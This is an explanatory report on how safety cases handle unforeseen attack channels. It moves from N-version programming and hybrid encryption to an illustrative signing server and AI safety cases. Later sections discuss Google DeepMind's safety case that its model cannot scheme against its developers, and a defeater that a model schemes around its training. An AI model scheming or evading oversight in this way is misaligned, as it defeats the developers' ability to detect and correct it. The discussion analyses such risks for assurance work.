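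Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The same faults occurred at both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

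The published counts imply that a program picked at random failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a random pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore still reduced failures by a factor of about 54. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been nearly 2,000. In the beta-factor model, a 54-fold reduction corresponds to a shared cause behind about 2% of failures.

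Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not apply to other programs and doesn't mean that using several versions never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Versions written by a single model may share more mistakes than the students' programs did, and an attacker could use the same model to search for an input that makes most of them fail.

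### Hybrid encryption

Cryptographers can combine layers based on different mathematics. Before a browser and a website exchange private data, they have to agree on a secret session key. With X25519MLKEM768, a common hybrid method, they agree on two secrets. One comes from X25519, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the other from ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard. If these secrets are s1 and s2, the session key is

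K = H(s1, s2),

where H is a function that mixes its inputs so thoroughly that knowing only one of them doesn't help anyone find K. An attacker has to break both methods. This also protects against someone who records the connection today and hopes to decrypt it later, as *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) explains.

Standards bodies and security agencies disagree about whether to keep the older half. Ivezic (2026), in *The Hybrid Question*, collects their positions as of October:

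| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| Germany's BSI | Recommends hybrids |
| France's ANSSI | Strongly recommends them for products that protect data beyond 2030, including for signatures |
| EU certification guidance | Says lattice schemes such as ML-KEM should not be used alone |
| Britain's NCSC | Treats hybrids as an interim step towards using only the new methods |
| Australia's ASD | Neither recommends nor prohibits them, and expects a move to only the new methods |
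| America's NSA | Doesn't require them and excludes them from its eventual national security systems |
| IETF (internet standards) | Recommends X25519MLKEM768 and has approved ML-KEM alone without recommending it |

The European bodies mainly worry that the new mathematics, or the code that implements it, will turn out to be weak. Bernstein argued similarly on cr.yp.to (2024) that keeping the older layer "shouldn't be controversial". The American, British and Australian agencies give more weight to complexity. A hybrid needs two sets of code, and its users will have to migrate a second time to remove the older half. The White House budget office called hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" in a memo. The extra data matters little, since X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction to the more than 1,000 that ML-KEM uses.

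Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In July a researcher described an attack on wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, that recovered about 98% of the numbers in a reused ML-KEM private key. Ivezic points out that the flaw was in the code rather than the mathematics, and that the older half of a hybrid would have remained intact. The December weaknesses are a strong reason to add ML-KEM to older systems, since Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards rest on different mathematical principles. But if Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are no longer safe, X25519 adds little protection to ML-KEM, and a larger curve might be a better choice.

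One faulty random-number generator could defeat both halves. Both take their secret numbers from it, so an attacker who can predict those numbers can calculate s1 and s2 without solving either mathematical problem. Memory corruption could also expose both secrets. In a downgrade attack, the attacker tricks the two computers into using a weaker method. A smart attacker would probably look for one of these weaknesses before trying to solve both mathematical problems.

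Hybrid key exchange protects secrecy but not the company's signatures. The server could sign each update with both an old and a new scheme, but customers' computers must then require both signatures to be valid. If each scheme has an independent 10% chance of being broken, an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to forge an update when both signatures are required, and a 19% chance when either one is enough.

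The team could also use hash-based signatures, whose security depends on a hash function instead of lattices or elliptic curves. The EU guidance accepts them on their own, and the NSA specifies two such schemes for signing software. Whichever scheme the team chooses, anyone who steals the server gets every key on it. To protect against this, the company would need to require signatures from two servers in different buildings with different staff.

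### When a layer adds a way in

An attacker can also attack any protection a system has. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, note that American nuclear regulators and NASA require important systems to tolerate failures, partly because unknown causes can affect any component. But they warn that redundancy can add cost and complexity, and that every modification can introduce new ways to fail.

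Suppose a new layer stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but its own flaws add a 0.3% yearly chance of a breach. If the yearly risk was 2% without the layer, adding it cuts the risk to 0.2% + 0.3%, or 0.5%. If the risk was only 0.2%, the total rises to 0.32%. The layer is worth adding only if the original risk is above about 0.33%. The signing-server team began with an estimate of 0.1% for its listed channels, so its decision would depend largely on how much risk it thinks comes from channels it hasn't listed.

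The team can reduce this problem by choosing layers that can block actions but not take them. If a virus scanner has full control of the server, a bug in it could let an attacker steal the signing key. If the scanner runs on a separate machine that can only reject files, the worst it can do is approve a bad file or block a good one.

### Limiting what a breach can cost

The company can also limit how much an attacker gains from a breach. An attacker can't steal customer records that the company never collected, whatever method they use. A malicious update to a photo editor can't read a customer's email if the operating system blocks the editor from accessing it, unless the attacker can also bypass that restriction.

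Replacing one valuable key with several can make a total loss much less likely without changing the average loss. Suppose the company has a million customers and a 1% yearly chance of losing its one key. On average, 10,000 customers a year are exposed. If it divides the customers equally among ten keys on ten servers, each with an independent 1% risk, the average is still 10,000. The chance of losing at least one key rises to 9.6%, but losing all ten in the same year becomes extremely unlikely.

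Under the directors' 1% limit on any breach, this would count as a large increase in risk, even though it nearly rules out the worst outcome. They would need a separate limit for breaches that affect most customers. But if the ten servers are identical, an attacker may be able to get all ten keys through one channel nobody imagined, so the worst outcome could still be almost as likely as before.

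### Detecting and reversing harm

Many failures give some warning before they do serious damage. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend describing a system's normal behaviour in advance and investigating every departure from it, because a small anomaly can reveal an unknown failure mode. O-ring damage and foam strikes had both occurred on Shuttle flights before they led to the loss of Challenger and Columbia. An attacker will try to avoid causing anomalies, so the company also needs a check that the attacker can't avoid.

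One option is a public log. Customers' computers could refuse to install an update until its hash had been in the log for two days. The company would compare every entry with its list of releases, and could block any update it didn't recognise before customers installed it. This would work whether the attacker had bribed an operator, measured the chip's power consumption or solved the underlying mathematics. But it would delay urgent security fixes by two days, and wouldn't catch malicious code hidden in a genuine release. An attacker might try to take over both the log and the computer that checks it, so the company should run them separately.

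Recovery also requires a way to replace whatever has failed. Chrome has announced that from 15 March 2027 it will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common type of 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the real measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms quickly, rather than faith in any one of them. The signing company would need a secure way to send customers a new public key without relying on the stolen key to authorise the change.

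Some harm can't be undone. The company can revoke a forged update and repair many of the affected computers, but it can't take back a secret an attacker has learned. If someone has already recorded a conversation protected only by a broken cipher, changing the cipher will protect only later conversations.

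## What should a safety case say about unimagined attacks?

Better design can lower the risk from channels nobody has listed, but it can't show that none are left. The signing-server team still has to write a safety case, which the directors have to accept or reject. The team has added the mathematics of the signatures to its list, bringing the total to thirteen channels, and has to decide what to write about a possible fourteenth.

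### Defeaters and residual doubts

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as proof that an operator has taken a bribe. An undermining defeater is a problem with the evidence, such as a penetration test being out of date. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, a reader might agree that all thirteen channels are well guarded and still doubt that the server is safe, because there may be a fourteenth. This doubt applies to every safety case that argues from a list.

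In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby say the team must search systematically for defeaters and record how it responded to each one. Until the team has dealt with a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. The goal is an "indefeasible" justification, one challenged so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

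The team can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. Good evidence may show that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is still possible. The engineers can estimate how likely a third fault is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether to accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that they make this decision consciously and record it in the safety case.

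Engineers have data on a third fault because it is much like the first two, but they have none on a channel nobody has imagined. The rules for accepting a doubt are also less clear for such channels. The 2022 report allows engineers to accept residual risks that are "acceptable or unavoidable". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes accepted doubts as ones that engineers have "shown to pose negligible risk". Nobody can show that about unlisted channels, so a strict reader of the 2025 phrase would reject every system. Unlisted channels are always unavoidable, so a lenient reader of the 2022 phrase could approve any system. The 2025 phrase comes from a short summary and may not be a deliberate change, but a team that uses the method has to choose between these readings.

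Counting defeaters doesn't solve the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called a Baconian probability. A team that has resolved 18 of 20 defeaters writes it as 18|20. Despite its name, the measure isn't a probability, because nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. It also leaves out defeaters that nobody has raised, so a team that thought of only two defeaters and resolved both would report 2|2.

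### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for an AI model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. They started with a published template that includes the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting this claim with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues wrote an argument for the claim, using invented details. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody understands, so the argument depends on the developer reacting quickly after release. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack within one day, update the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more.

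This part of the argument needs seven probabilities. Each of the three steps has one for its evidence and one for a supporting assumption, and the seventh is for an assumption that connects the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of 17%. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts here total 150%, so the confidence is zero. For an overall confidence of 95%, each of the seven would have to be about 99.3%, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A complete safety case is much larger, and with 100 elements at 99.3% each, the product would be only about 50%.

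These percentages measure confidence in an argument, not the chance of a breach. To use them in the formula from Ord and colleagues, the signing-server team would also need the chance of a breach if its argument were wrong.

Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a panel of experts and estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters to the template was real. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the possibility that a model schemes to get around its training. Ten repeat runs varied by only a few percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. The seven defeaters were quite different, so such similar estimates suggest that the panel hardly distinguished between them. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters in an earlier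 test on 100 forecasting questions, but nobody can run the same test for attacks that haven't happened.

Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the two calculations for general use, because they give very low confidence for any large argument, whatever its structure. A more thorough argument can get a lower score, since every extra claim adds some doubt.

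The newer method from Bloomfield and Rushby takes account of how claims support one another. Suppose testing and a code review each give 90% confidence that a program has no hidden functions. Multiplying these figures gives 81%, which is lower than either check gives alone. But if either check would be enough by itself and their errors are independent, the confidence is 99%. Even the higher figure doesn't cover a danger that neither check can detect, such as a chip that leaks the key through its power consumption.

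Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that better arithmetic can't fix. Attackers have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, so the claim that the developer would notice a novel attack within a day is doubtful. If the developer accepts this as a residual doubt, it has to estimate how likely a novel attack is and how much harm the attack could do before anyone notices. But the argument relied on monitoring because nobody could make those estimates. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, by arguing that people could withstand an attack nobody foresaw.

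### What AI developers write now

Most AI companies don't promise to look for risks outside their existing categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on commitments to identify unknown risks before release. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, for brief hints that testing might reveal new or emerging risks. In its first policy, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but it left that promise out of its later policy.

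The companies did somewhat better on looking for new risks after release, where Meta scored 63%. None got any credit for defining its risk tolerance entirely in numbers, as a probability and a severity. An outside reviewer therefore has no limit like the directors' 1% to compare a risk estimate with.

The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more than they promise. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but scored 0% because the practice wasn't in its policy. It has since replaced the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. A California law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, which gives companies a reason not to promise a search whose success they can't guarantee.

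Unlike most developers, Google DeepMind published a safety case. It argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't want. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both to understand its own situation and to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

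Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and called them important, but said the case would hold in the near future. DeepMind didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody could properly accept those risks while the defeaters were unresolved, and they didn't assess confidence in the case any further.

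They also found counterexamples to the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither disaster involved stealth. In each case, a single change passed the ordinary checks and reached a system that could do great damage. An AI model with similar access might therefore cause severe harm without the skill at stealth that Google DeepMind's argument required.

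Both accidents were well known, so the reviewers' success doesn't show that they could find a channel that depends on facts none of them knows. Bloomfield also helped invent the standard they applied. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case for a deployment decision or only as research. They praised the case as more explicit than most public explanations of why a model is safe.

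Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to rest on developers having found nothing wrong with a model at release. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they base their safety arguments mainly on decisions they made throughout the design process. Clean test results are especially weak evidence of safety from attacks through unlisted channels, because the tests may never have covered those channels.

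### The signing server by five methods

The signing-server team can calculate a figure for its safety case in several ways. All the inputs in this table are illustrative, and the listed risk is the team's original estimate of 0.1% a year for its first twelve channels.

| Method | Input | Result | What the result measures | Against the 1% yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin ratio | Listed risk of 0.1% a year and a ratio of 4 | 0.5% a year | Total risk, if the server resembles new rockets and reactors | Passes |
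| Cipher record | 12 of 48 designs broken in about 4.8 years | About 6% a year | How often researchers publicly broke new designs | Fails |
| Failed attacks | No success in 300 attempts | Up to 1% per attempt | 95% upper limit for the same kind of attempt | Depends on the number of attempts |
| Quiet years | Ten years without a breach, and 90% confidence that no usable unlisted channel exists | At most 0.47% a year, including the listed 0.1% | Worst case for a breach rate that doesn't change | Passes |
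| Proof | Assumptions with a 3%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being false | Up to 4.1% | Judged chance that the proof doesn't apply | No verdict yet |

The team can't average these results, because they measure different things. The margin ratio gives a yearly risk for the whole server, but it is based mostly on accidents. The cipher record covers only the mathematics of the signatures. Its yearly figure is 1 − (36/48)^(1/4.8), or 5.8%, which includes any design that researchers showed to be weaker than claimed, even if nobody could have forged a signature in practice. To get a breach rate, the team must multiply that figure by the chance that an attacker would use such a weakness before the company switched schemes. If that chance is 10%, the risk is about 0.6% a year.

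Failed attacks give an upper limit on the chance of success per attempt, so the team also has to guess how many attempts attackers will make. With one attempt a year, the limit for the year is 1%. With 100 independent attempts, it rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. That is still an upper limit, not an estimate of how likely a breach is. Applying Laplace's rule to the same 300 failures gives about a 25% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. To bring the upper limit for 100 attempts down to 1%, the team would need about 30,000 failed attempts.

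The proof's 4.1% isn't a yearly rate, because each assumption is either true or false, and a false one does no harm until an attacker exploits it. If an attacker had a 10% chance each year of exploiting a false assumption, the proof would leave a risk of up to 0.41% a year. With a 50% chance, the risk would be up to about 2% a year. Both figures cover only the signing software, one of the thirteen channels.

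Combining methods can also push the estimate over the limit. If the team adds the 0.6% for the mathematics to the 0.5% from the margin ratio, the total is 1.1%, just above the limit. But the mathematics is now a listed channel, so the team could argue that the margin should apply to it too. The listed risk would then be 0.7%, and a ratio of 4 would make the total 3.5%. The smaller total is easier to defend, because the cipher record already includes attacks that surprised the designers. The larger one may still be right if the 10% guess was too low.

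The choice of reference class largely determines whether the server passes. The server is a complex system, uses a cryptographic scheme and has resisted some attacks, so each record is somewhat relevant. Results also vary within a record. Under the guidelines for spacecraft, a margin ratio of 1 gives 0.2% a year and a ratio of 9 gives exactly 1%. In the cipher record, the designs that NIST selected after the first round failed at about 9% a year, and those it did not select failed at about 2%.

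A team can therefore choose the reference class that gives the result it wants, such as rockets to win approval or ciphers to get a bigger security budget. To prevent this, the directors could ask the team to choose and justify its reference classes before calculating anything, and to report the results for the classes it rejected. It makes sense to use each record for the part of the risk it most resembles, with the cipher record for the mathematics, bug records for the software and a margin for the rest. A record of attacks on offline signing servers would fit better than any of these, but it would omit thefts that nobody noticed.

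### Ways to write down the remaining risk

The team could give unlisted channels their own line in the estimate, with a range. Based on the calculations above, that range might be 0.1% to 2.8% a year. The low end is the risk if the team missed as much as it found in the first twelve channels, and the high end is the risk if it missed four times the total for all thirteen. The listed channels now account for 0.7%, which leaves only 0.3% under the limit, and the range includes values above and below 0.3%.

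Critics say that such figures look more precise than they are. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording doubts, warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Challenger launch, where managers relied on numerical estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the O-rings. But they also describe how officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Stating the probability as a number would reveal such a disagreement. A range is more useful if the team explains where both ends come from, because readers can then challenge the assumptions.

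A fixed margin is simpler and harder to adjust to get the desired answer. Its main drawback is that it discourages people from looking for channels. With a margin ratio of 4, a team that starts with a listed risk of 0.1% and finds another channel worth 0.1% sees its total rise from 0.5% to the limit of 1%, even though the server is no more dangerous than before. The directors could avoid this by setting the allowance in percentage points before the search begins. They would then need some other reason to increase it if the search kept finding unexpected channels.

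Cryptographers usually limit their claims to attackers with stated abilities. The team could similarly claim that the risk is at most 0.4% a year from attackers who have no help from staff and no AI models better than those now on sale. People can test a claim like this, but customers also face attackers it doesn't cover. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a stronger attacker targets the server. The server then meets the 1% limit only if such an attacker's chance of success is below about 12%. Because the claim excludes the unknown risk from stronger attackers, the team might leave that risk out of the total. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category, contextual doubt, for uncertainties about a system's surroundings that its developer can't control.

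The team could also give the safety case an expiry date and list events that would trigger an earlier review. Google DeepMind's reviewers recommend asking how long a case is valid and why. They point out that a case like Google DeepMind's depends on AI lacking certain abilities, and that developers are working to build some of them. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the assumptions behind each judgement, so that reviewers can reopen a judgement when circumstances change. For the signing server, obvious triggers would be a published attack on its chip or a tester finding a channel that wasn't on the list.

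An expiry date doesn't make the server safer while the approval lasts. If the risk is 6% a year, a two-month approval covers a risk of only about 1%, but six consecutive approvals add up to the same 6%. Reviews reduce the risk only if they find something and the company acts on it. A list of triggers, like a list of channels, can also be incomplete, and the theft of a key may not trigger anything. Expiry works best against changes that people can see coming, such as the release of a better AI model.

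Limiting an attack's consequences avoids the need to estimate how likely an unlisted channel is. Suppose the company has a million customers, releases each update to 1% of them and waits two days before sending it to the rest. The team could then claim that a malicious update would reach at most 10,000 customers before anyone could notice it. An attacker could get around this by writing malicious code that does nothing for a month, or by taking over the release system as well. The directors would need a separate limit on the number of customers affected.

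Finally, the team could refuse to certify the server because nobody can bound the risk from unlisted channels. But the same reasoning would block every system, including whatever the company used instead. Kaplan and Garrick made this point about reactors. Also, if the company stops signing updates, customers don't get repairs for flaws that attackers already know about.

This objection is stronger against a general refusal than against refusing a particular claim. If the team has good evidence that the risk is below 5% but poor evidence that it is below 1%, it can certify the first figure and refuse the second without rejecting every possible server. The directors can still approve the server if the alternatives are worse, but they should record that they are making an exception to their own limit.

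The team doesn't have to choose only one of these approaches. In the illustrative entry below, it gives a range, refuses the 1% claim, limits the consequences and sets an expiry date:

> The server may have channels that are not among our thirteen. We estimate that such channels carry a risk of 0.1% to 2.8% a year. The low figure assumes that we missed as much risk as we found in the first twelve channels, and the high figure assumes that we missed four times the risk of all thirteen. The listed channels carry another 0.7%, so the total could exceed the 1% limit, and we do not claim that the server meets it. We claim that a malicious update can reach at most 10,000 customers in its first two days, unless the attacker also controls the release system. We ask the directors to accept the remaining doubt until 30 June 2027. We will review it sooner if anyone finds an unlisted channel, publishes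 an attack on our chip or signature scheme, or releases an AI model that can break a protection we rely on.

A director who reads this can ask why the team chose a factor of four, or whether the first release could go to fewer customers.
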